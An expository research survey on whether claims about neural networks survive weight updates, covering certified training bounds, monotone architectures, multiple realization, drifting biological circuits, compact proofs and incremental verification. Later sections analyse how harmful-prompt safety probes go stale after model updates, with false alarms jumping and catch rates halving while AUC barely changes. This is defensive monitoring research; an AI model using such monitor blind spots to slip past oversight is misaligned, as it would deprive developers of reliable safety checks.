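A developer who knows the update rule but not the exact data may be able to calculate which weights training could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes a set that contains every weight setting training could reach under specified changes to the dataset. Finding the exact set is intractable for large models, so the method uses a larger set that is easier to describe, such as a box. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses such sets to bound how much the loss on an example can differ between the models they contain.

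Suppose the target y in the two-weight example could be anything from −1 to 1, so that the error is between 0 and 2. From (1, 1), one step of size 0.1 gives a slope between 0.64 and 1, so the claim "f is increasing" survives for any target in that range. From (10, 0.1), the slope could fall to about −19, so knowing the range of targets isn't enough to guarantee that the claim survives.

Some properties hold at every weight setting because the architecture guarantees them. For example, if a network's weights are all non-negative and its activation functions never decrease, raising an input can't lower any unit in the first layer, so it can't lower any unit in later layers or the output. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) traces this construction to work from the 1990s. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) keeps the weights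 non-negative by making each one the square of a freely trained number.

In the two-weight example, the function becomes f(x) = v2²v1²x, and training adjusts v1 and v2. If v1² = 10 and v2² = 0.1, the weights are those of network B. The same gradient step now changes v2 from about 0.316 to −0.316. Its square is still 0.1, so the slope falls only to 0.96. A step could make the slope zero but not negative. The architecture therefore guarantees that f never decreases, which is slightly weaker than "f is increasing".

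*Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) states the general principle for a different kind of monotone layer: a property that holds at every permitted weight setting holds throughout training with any optimizer, loss or dataset. The guarantee ends if a later update bypasses the construction, for example by training the squared weights directly. It is also hard to see how to build in a property such as refusing harmful requests, which has no simple mathematical definition.

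If the architecture does not guarantee a claim, predicting whether the claim will survive an update requires knowing both the weights and the update rule, and testing the network's outputs reveals neither. The weights determine where the update starts, and the rule determines where it can lead, whether through the step size, the training objective or a projection that keeps the weights inside a certified region.

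## Whether more abstract claims survive more updates

Networks with very different weights can sort the same list, so the claim that a network sorts seems safer from a weight update than a claim about one of its neurons. The general argument runs as follows:

1. An abstract claim is true at more weight settings than a concrete one.
2. A claim that is true at more weight settings is more likely to be true after an update.
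3. Function-level claims therefore last longer than mechanism-level claims.

Neither premise is true in general, although the conclusion does hold when the concrete claim implies the abstract one.

### When one claim implies another

If claim C implies claim D, every weight setting that makes C true also makes D true, so S(C) ⊆ S(D). D therefore survives every update that C survives, and we don't need premise 2 to show this. For example, a complete list of the nine weights in the original |x1 − x2| network implies that the output is |x1 − x2|, which implies that swapping the inputs leaves the output unchanged. Each of these claims survives at least as long as the one before it.

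Most claims about mechanisms are far less complete. For example, the claim that the weight from x1 to unit 1 is 1 implies nothing about the output. It stayed true when raising another weight to 1.2 broke the symmetry between the inputs.

When neither claim implies the other, the more abstract one can have the smaller survival set. The weight claim leaves eight of the nine weights free, but the claim that the output is exactly |x1 − x2| leaves at most five. Rescaling each of the two working units gives two free numbers. The idle unit gives three more, because its outgoing weight can take any value and its two incoming weights can take any values at or below zero. Other ways of computing the same function, such as the one in update 4, also leave at most five free.

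### A step from the current weights

Premise 2 would be true if each update picked new weights at random from all possible settings. But a real update starts from the current weights and moves a limited distance in a particular direction. Whether a claim survives depends on how far its survival set extends in that direction.

Suppose a network has a single weight. Claim A is true when the weight is between 0 and 100, and claim B is true when it is between 95 and 105. A's survival set is ten times as long as B's. But if the weight is 99.9 and an update adds 1, the new weight is 100.9, which makes A false but leaves B true. Subtracting 10 instead would leave A true and make B false.

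Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, and the activations in Chopra's fine-tuned models stayed close to the originals. The direction the weights move depends on the training data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) compared matrices in the attention layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, before and after fine-tuning. The main directions of the matrices hardly changed, and most of the small difference related to the new task. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the strongest directions in the difference matched concepts such as "alpine flowers". A claim with a large survival set can therefore still fail if the training data push the weights toward the set's nearest edge.

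### The purpose of the update

Developers quantize a model to make it cheaper to run while preserving its behaviour, so claims about behaviour tend to survive, while claims about the exact values of weights fail. Developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, so if the training works, at least one claim about behaviour becomes false. For example, if a model learns to answer questions it used to refuse, the claim that it refuses them is now false, even if most of the old mechanism remains beneath what training added. Whether claims about behaviour outlast less abstract claims can therefore depend on the update.

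A better reason than premise 2 to expect some function-level claims to last is that developers test the behaviours they care about and reject updates that break them. They are unlikely to reject an update because the "dog" neuron in Llama has changed its role. This reason applies only to claims about behaviours that somebody tests.

### Multiple realization

Philosophers of mind call the idea behind premise 1 multiple realization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 criticized the view that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains differ so much that they probably share no single physical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain.

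Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974. If many physical states can realize one psychological state, a physical version of a psychological law would have to list them all, and such a list is unlikely to appear in any law of physics. Zenon Pylyshyn later gave the example of a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Knowing what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends, we can predict that the next digit will be 1. A description of one person's neurons and muscles would not give us a rule that also covers other people.

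These examples compare different creatures or people. A later version of the argument is about a single brain over time, which is closer to a weight update. Ronald Endicott pointed to evidence that different neural structures can support the same function in one person after an injury, during development or when a task's demands change.

In a 2016 book, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro accept that multiple realization occurs but argue that it is rarer than its defenders assume. They count two systems as an example only if the systems perform the same function in relevantly different ways. In one experiment, researchers redirected the visual input of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but less well than normal ones. Polger and Shapiro therefore deny that the two kinds of ferret brain realize the same function.

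In a related objection, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that philosophers often describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which exaggerates the mismatch between them. The same problem arises if we compare "the network sorts" with "this weight is exactly 1". A looser mechanism-level claim, such as "some neuron in this layer promotes the word 'dog'", would be a fairer comparison.

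Artificial networks provide clearer examples than ferrets do. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight preserves every output exactly. Kenneth Aizawa describes similar cases in biology, where a change in one property compensates for a change in another. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting networks also perform one task in different ways. But the fact that a function can be realized in many ways does not show that an update will move a network from one to another.

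The mechanism is still relevant to finding the function. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, illustrate this with chess. Someone who doesn't know the rules could guess from their matching size and shape that the pieces in the front row all move alike. If the players replace the pieces with coconuts, the rules stay the same but this clue is gone. A function-level claim about a network can likewise outlast the evidence that first supported it.

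### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Neuroscience has a quantitative example of the same idea. A small circuit in the lobster's nervous system produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses (connections between neurons). They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

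In about 20% of the combinations, the neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasts, and compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 2.2% of all combinations, every feature was within the range found in the animals. Even across this group, six of the seven synapses covered the full range of tested strengths, from absent to very strong.

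The exception was the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron. Its strength was at most 3 nanosiemens in 99.9% of the circuits that met all 15 criteria. Three of the six strengths tested were that low, so the claim that this synapse is weak is true of half of all the circuits tested.

| Claim about a simulated circuit | Share of circuits where it is true |
|---|---|
| The LP-to-PY synapse is at most 3 nS | 50% |
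| The neurons fire in the right order | 20% |
| All 15 features are within the range found in lobsters | 2.2% |
| All 15 features are within 10% of those of one chosen circuit | 0.001–0.003% |

The simulations support the idea that many mechanisms can produce one function, but they also contain a counterexample to premise 1. The mechanism-level claim in the first row is true of more circuits than any of the function-level claims below it. It is also true of almost every circuit that satisfies the third-row claim, so a change that preserves a realistic rhythm will usually leave the claim about the synapse true.

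The models are simplified, and in *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether real circuits are built with such varied parameters. The simulations also compare separate circuits rather than following one circuit through a change, so they provide little evidence for or against premise 2.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) took 100 models with similar rhythms but very different parameters and changed the parameters at random by up to 100%. Some models lost the rhythm much more easily than others, and all of them were more sensitive to changes inside the neurons than to changes in the synapses. The claim that the circuit produces the rhythm has the same survival set for all 100 models, but its chance of surviving differed because the models started at different distances from the edge of that set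 and the changes went in different directions.

Real animals that behave alike can also respond differently to the same change. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014), in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, studied sea slugs that swam about equally well until the researchers cut a nerve connecting two parts of the brain. In recordings from isolated brains, blocking this connection reduced one animal's swimming pattern from six bursts to two and another's from six to five. The severity of the impairment depended on the strength of one inhibitory synapse. When the researchers strengthened or weakened that synapse, they changed the effect of the injury but not the circuit's normal operation. Cutting a nerve is a cruder change than a training step, but the result resembles the proof that networks with identical outputs can behave differently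 after the same update.

### Drifting neurons and stable behaviour

The closest biological parallel to repeated weight updates is representational drift, in which neurons gradually change what they respond to while behaviour stays the same. In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) tracked neurons for a month while mice navigated a virtual maze. Of the neurons that responded strongly to particular locations, 60% changed their preferred location within two weeks and 80% within 30 days, while the mice's performance stayed stable.

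In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) used the same recordings to test linear decoders, which work like the probes described earlier. A decoder fitted to read a mouse's position from its neurons on one day became less accurate as days passed. A single decoder fitted to several days together did better than it would have if the drift had been random, but somewhat worse than a new decoder for each day. Changing the single decoder's weights by about 12–25% per session removed most of that disadvantage.

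In these mice, claims about behaviour lasted longer than claims about single neurons. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) summarizes one group of theories that explain this as continued learning that moves the brain among equivalent solutions. There is some evidence that artificial networks drift similarly. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produces drift that resembles the drift in mice.

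The comparison with model updates is weak in two respects. The mice kept practising a task that earned them a reward, which gave their brains a chance to correct any harmful change, whereas fine-tuning on a new task usually includes no practice on the old one. The experiments also focused on a behaviour that the mice had already learned well, so they don't show how often other behaviours change.

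Second, some measured drift has causes other than changed connections. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes a mechanism that works while connections stay fixed, and *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) attributes part of the drift to differences in behaviour, such as how much an animal runs. Third, drift is not universal. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* (2024) cites studies in which neurons in several brain areas kept the same responses over time.

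### The trade-off between content and durability

Weakening a claim never makes it fail sooner, because the original claim implies the weaker one. But the weaker claim rules out less. One measure of a claim's content is −log₂ p bits, where p is the share of all settings for which the claim is true. In the lobster simulations, the claim that the neurons fire in the right order has 2.3 bits, the claim that all 15 features are realistic has 5.5, and the claim that the rhythm closely matches one particular circuit's has at least 15.

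This trade-off applies to stronger and weaker versions of the same claim. A detailed claim can still survive an update. For example, if an adapter changes only a model's attention layers, a complete list of all the other weights is certain to remain true.

Weak claims can also survive an update that breaks the network. If an update makes all six incoming weights in the |x1 − x2| network negative, the output is 0 for every permitted input. The network no longer computes a distance, but swapping the inputs still leaves the output unchanged because the output is constant.

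Shapiro raised a similar problem for multiple realization. He argued that if two systems perform a function in truly different ways, they have so little in common that the laws true of both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Pylyshyn's prediction about the emergency call suggests that some abstract claims are more useful than such laws. But the more mechanisms a claim has to cover, the harder it is to keep informative.

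One round of fine-tuning could falsify the claim that a model refuses every request for help with making a nerve agent. The weaker claim that it refuses some requests would survive almost any update, but it gives a developer no reason to think the model is safe to release.

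## What it costs to recheck a claim after an update

A claim that is unlikely to survive an update can still be easy to recheck. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the claim that one particular weight is exactly 1 will probably become false, but anyone with the new file can check it by reading one number. The verified properties of the income-prediction network that Pham and Sun retrained were harder to recheck. They all survived, but confirming this required running the verifier again.

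For a model that changes often, how easy a claim is to recheck can matter more than how many updates it survives. A claim that fails after half of all updates is still useful if a one-minute test catches each failure.

### Computation, labels and human work

| | Computation | Labelled data | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen check | One run of the stored test on the new weights | Usually none beyond the stored labels | Almost none |
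| Refit check | The same, plus training a new probe, dictionary or alignment map | Often thousands of examples for a probe, none for a sparse autoencoder | Little for a probe, more if new features need names |
| Rediscovery | A new search for circuits or features | Whatever the new tests require | Most of the cost, because researchers have to form and test new hypotheses |

After an update, researchers can reuse stored labels that describe the inputs, such as whether a prompt is harmful, but not labels that describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it refused.

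The amount of work needed for refitting varies widely. Shire and Kim, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained each probe on 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. Refitting an algorithm claim can take a lot of computation because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, a search may have to test many possible maps. Distributed alignment search reduces this computation by training a single map instead of listing candidates.

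Rediscovery is harder to automate. A program can search for a circuit, but Sun and Toneva note that working out what its parts do usually takes significant manual effort. Their test of whether two models share an algorithm could sometimes replace this step once researchers have found the circuit in the updated model. On the John-and-Mary task, the test needed only ten altered variants of each model and 200 sentences.

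### A proof that runs on any weights

Researchers can sometimes do the laborious human work once and leave only computation for later networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact-proofs method, in which a program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, then returns a worst-case bound on its performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

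They first studied one network in detail. Its single attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Across the networks they trained, raising a number by 1 multiplied its share of attention by about 3.4, so 20 would receive about 41 times as much attention as 17.

Their proofs have two parts:

- *A general argument:* for every possible setting of the weights, the result of a certain computation is no higher than the network's true accuracy.
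- *A computation:* the calculation itself, run on the weights of one network.

If θ stands for the weights and C for the computation, the general argument establishes that

C(θ) ≤ accuracy(θ) for every θ.

After an update, only the computation has to run again. It needs no labelled data, because the task itself defines the right answer.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting weights and ran the computations on all of them, rather than updating a trained network. Separately trained networks usually differ in their weights far more than a network differs from its fine-tuned version, so this is a demanding test of whether the proofs carry over to new weights. But every network learned the same task with the same architecture, which makes the test easier.

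| Proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.702 |

Checking every input means running all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. The cubic proof avoids most of them. Because an attention head outputs a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can prove that the network must be right on the sequence 3, 8, 20, 12 if it is right on certain simpler ones. The simpler sequences keep 12 last and 20 as the largest number, and use at most one other number from the original, as in 3, 3, 20, 12 or 8, 20, 8, 12. The proof therefore has to cover at most 64³ combinations of numbers, about 262,000.

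The sub-cubic proof checks only two numbers at a time and uses the worst case for the third. The worst cases for different parts of the network may never occur together, so the proof fails to count many correct answers. Separating the average effect of one part from its variation around that average avoided some of this loss, raising the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

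The amount of computation saved grows with the size of the task. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. These figures leave out the human work. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for this simple task, and they warn that any verification project requires a large fixed amount of effort.

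### Why a changed mechanism weakens the bound

The general argument covers every weight setting, including those of networks that work completely differently from the one the researchers studied. Wherever a network departs from the explanation, the computation counts the most damage the departure could do, so the guarantee gets weaker but remains true.

The |x1 − x2| network shows how this works. Suppose both inputs are between 0 and 10, and the explanation is the original set of weights. Unit i has incoming weights uᵢ and vᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ, and a star marks the values in the explanation. For any weights, the output differs from |x1 − x2| by at most

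Σᵢ [mᵢ|aᵢ − aᵢ*| + 10|aᵢ|(|uᵢ − uᵢ*| + |vᵢ − vᵢ*|)],

where mᵢ is the largest activation that the explanation allows for unit i, which is 10 for units 1 and 2 and 0 for the idle unit 3. The formula adds up the most that each changed weight could contribute to the error.

| Update | Guaranteed limit on the error | Actual largest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1: swap units 1 and 2 | 80 | 0 |
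| 2: rescale unit 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 3: outgoing weight 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4: new combination | 30 | 0 |

Every limit is correct, but only the limits for the original network and update 3 are informative. After update 4, the network still computes |x1 − x2| exactly, but the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 30, although the right answer is never above 10. A high limit after an update can therefore mean that the network performs worse, or that it performs as well as before but computes the answer differently. Matching the units before applying the formula would bring the limit for update 1 back to 0.

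Gross and colleagues found the same connection in trained networks. Several of their proofs that need less computation treat a number's share of attention as depending only on its size. Networks that fit this description more closely tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy, even when the proofs took the same amount of computation. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit explained about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

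In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the explanation a separate input to the verifier, which must return a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever explanation it is given. Their main networks learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. With their new explanation, the verifier ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from two earlier studies of the same task gave no useful guarantee.

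If an update moves a network to another mechanism, researchers can give the same verifier a new explanation. This refit check avoids the usual risk of a false pass, because the verifier's lower bound on accuracy can't exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. An unrestricted alignment map, by contrast, can make a wrong algorithm seem to fit.

### Errors that build up across layers

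Worst-case reasoning becomes a problem in deeper networks. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds an unexplained error of 0.01. After ten layers, the guaranteed limit is

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 10.23.

The actual error may be far smaller, because errors from different layers can partly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without showing why it happens. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. When they simplified each of four matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

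Later work has reduced the unexplained part in small networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that use the pizza procedure to add numbers modulo 59. Earlier accounts had described what the MLP produces but not how. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the neurons together approximate an integral. They could then bound the MLP's error by bounding the error of this approximation, without running all 59² pairs of inputs. They developed their interpretation on one network, and it also fitted another 150.

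A person still had to find each of these explanations and turn it into a proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general procedure that would construct a proof from a crosscoder. The crosscoder here is a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared code for many layers of a model. After an update, developers could train a new crosscoder and run the same procedure. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, each crosscoder training run took less than three hours on one graphics processor.

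So far, this procedure gives useful guarantees only for a single MLP layer, not for a whole model. It treats each neuron as if one feature determined its input, but in ordinary crosscoders the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of that input. Penalizing the contributions of other features during training raised this share to 80% and increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The remaining errors were too large for a proof about the full model.

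Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running any sample inputs. The method tracks the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and more detailed statistics from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it outperformed random sampling, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The main results cover only networks with random, untrained weights, and an estimate for a particular network can be wrong. If the method worked on trained models, developers could repeat the calculation after every update.

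### Reusing an earlier verification

Unlike compact proofs, most verifiers of behaviour don't need an explanation of the network, and they save work after an update by reusing parts of an earlier search. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) did this for verifiers that use branch and bound.

Suppose we want to prove that the |x1 − x2| network never gives a negative output after update 4, when it computes 2relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2) − relu(x1). For inputs between 0 and 10, a verifier that bounds each term separately gets a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, which is too weak. It can then split the problem according to whether the first relu is active. If x1 is at least x2, the output simplifies to x1 − x2, and otherwise it simplifies to x2 − x1. Neither can be negative, so the proof takes three calculations, including the inconclusive first bound.

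If an update raises the first coefficient from 2 to 2.2, a verifier that starts from scratch would repeat the inconclusive calculation. One that reuses the earlier split can go straight to the two cases, where the output is now 1.2(x1 − x2) or x2 − x1, and finish in two calculations. Reusing a split can't produce a false proof, because the two cases cover every input whatever the weights are and the verifier recalculates the bound in each. It can waste time if the split no longer helps.

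Larger problems need many splits, which form a tree. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, verifying the original network took nine calculations. Verifying the updated network took five when they started from the finished tree, and three when they also removed splits that had helped little. In their experiments, the method made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a maximum speedup of 43 times.

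Ugare and colleagues prove that the old and new trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain amount. The trees often stay similar after larger changes, such as quantization. The method requires both networks to have the same architecture, because each split refers to a particular ReLU unit.

Some other kinds of reuse work only while the weights stay fixed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of assumptions that a verifier has already ruled out, then uses them to check further properties of the same network. A changed weight could make a combination possible again, so the verifier would have to recheck the saved combinations after an update.

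Proof sharing stores part of a finished proof as a template. A template is a set of ranges for the activations at one layer, together with a proof that any activations within those ranges lead to an acceptable output. If the ranges for a new question fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The proof concerns only the layers after the template, so an update confined to earlier layers leaves it valid. If an update changes later layers, the verifier has to prove the template again.

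Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when templates save time. Their August 2026 study concerns many questions about one network rather than general weight updates, although earlier work had also reused templates on quantized versions of a network. In their model of the costs, a template at layer k of a network with L layers changes the speed by a factor of

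1 / [1 + q − ρ(L − k)/L],

where ρ is the share of questions that fit a template and q is the cost of creating and searching the templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. With seven layers, a template at layer 2 and q = 0.1, verification is about 1.5 times as fast if 60% of the questions fit. If only 10% fit, it is about 3% slower than without templates.

Whether questions can share a template depends largely on the ReLU units. A unit is stable for a question if its input is always positive or always negative over the permitted range. A template must allow for every unit that is unstable in any question it covers. If different questions make different units unstable, the template becomes too broad for the verifier to prove. Das and colleagues found that how much the unstable units differed between questions varied widely across networks and training methods. Their tool, FastCert,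 tests a small sample of questions first and avoids templates that are unlikely to help. It was only 13% faster on average than the previous template method.

### Cheap checks that miss the failure

A bad template only costs time. A cheap check that measures the wrong thing can make a failed claim seem to have survived.

Shire and Kim tested probes for harmful prompts across 16 updates to public language models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, giving 18 comparisons in two phases. In the first phase, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The phases also differed in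 prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

The worst case was the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Its false alarm rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Under Duan's AUC-based criteria, none of the 18 probes counted as stale.

The scores moved past a fixed threshold while their ranking hardly changed, as with the alarm on unit 1 in the rescaled |x1 − x2| network. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same. In the second phase, changes in the average and spread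 of the harmless scores together predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of cases.

The opposite failure, in which the probe misses more harmful prompts, is harder for a developer to notice because it produces fewer alarms. After an update from one instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B to the next, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, although its AUC fell by only 0.004. This was the only comparison of its kind, so it does not show how often updates cause such failures.

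The repair used 1,000 stored harmless prompts and required no new labels. Shire and Kim ran the prompts through each updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The stored prompts have to resemble those the probe will be used on, and with only 1,000 of them, a 1% threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores.

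Repairs that took more work would not necessarily have helped. Training a new probe typically changed the AUC by less than 0.01, because the ranking had barely worsened. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, as Duan did, also preserved the AUC but often left the false-alarm rate far from its target.

Resetting the threshold restores only the false-alarm rate. In the worst case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold, because harmful prompts scored higher too, and 35.1% with the new one. The new threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to 1% of harmless prompts, but the claim that the probe catches about 40% of harmful prompts was no longer true. Rechecking that claim requires labelled harmful prompts.

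A check must therefore test the quantity that the claim is about. General measures of how much a model has changed are no substitute. When Llama-3-8B became Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed above 0.99 at every layer tested, where 1 is a perfect match, yet the probe's false alarms more than tripled. The same rule applies to other kinds of claim:

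| Claim | Check that can miss a failure | Check that tests the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The probe flags 1% of harmless prompts | AUC | Count the flags on harmless prompts |
| A feature fires mainly on Python code | The dictionary's reconstruction error | Compare how often it fires on code and on other text |
| A circuit is enough to perform the task | The whole model's accuracy | Replace the activations outside the circuit |
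| No input in a given range changes the label | Accuracy on a test set | Run a verifier over the range |

The right check sometimes also needs the least data. Measuring AUC requires both harmful and harmless prompts, while counting false alarms requires only harmless ones. Across all the layers Shire and Kim tested in the first phase, recounting the flags on stored harmless prompts detected about 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while the criteria based on AUC detected about 2%.
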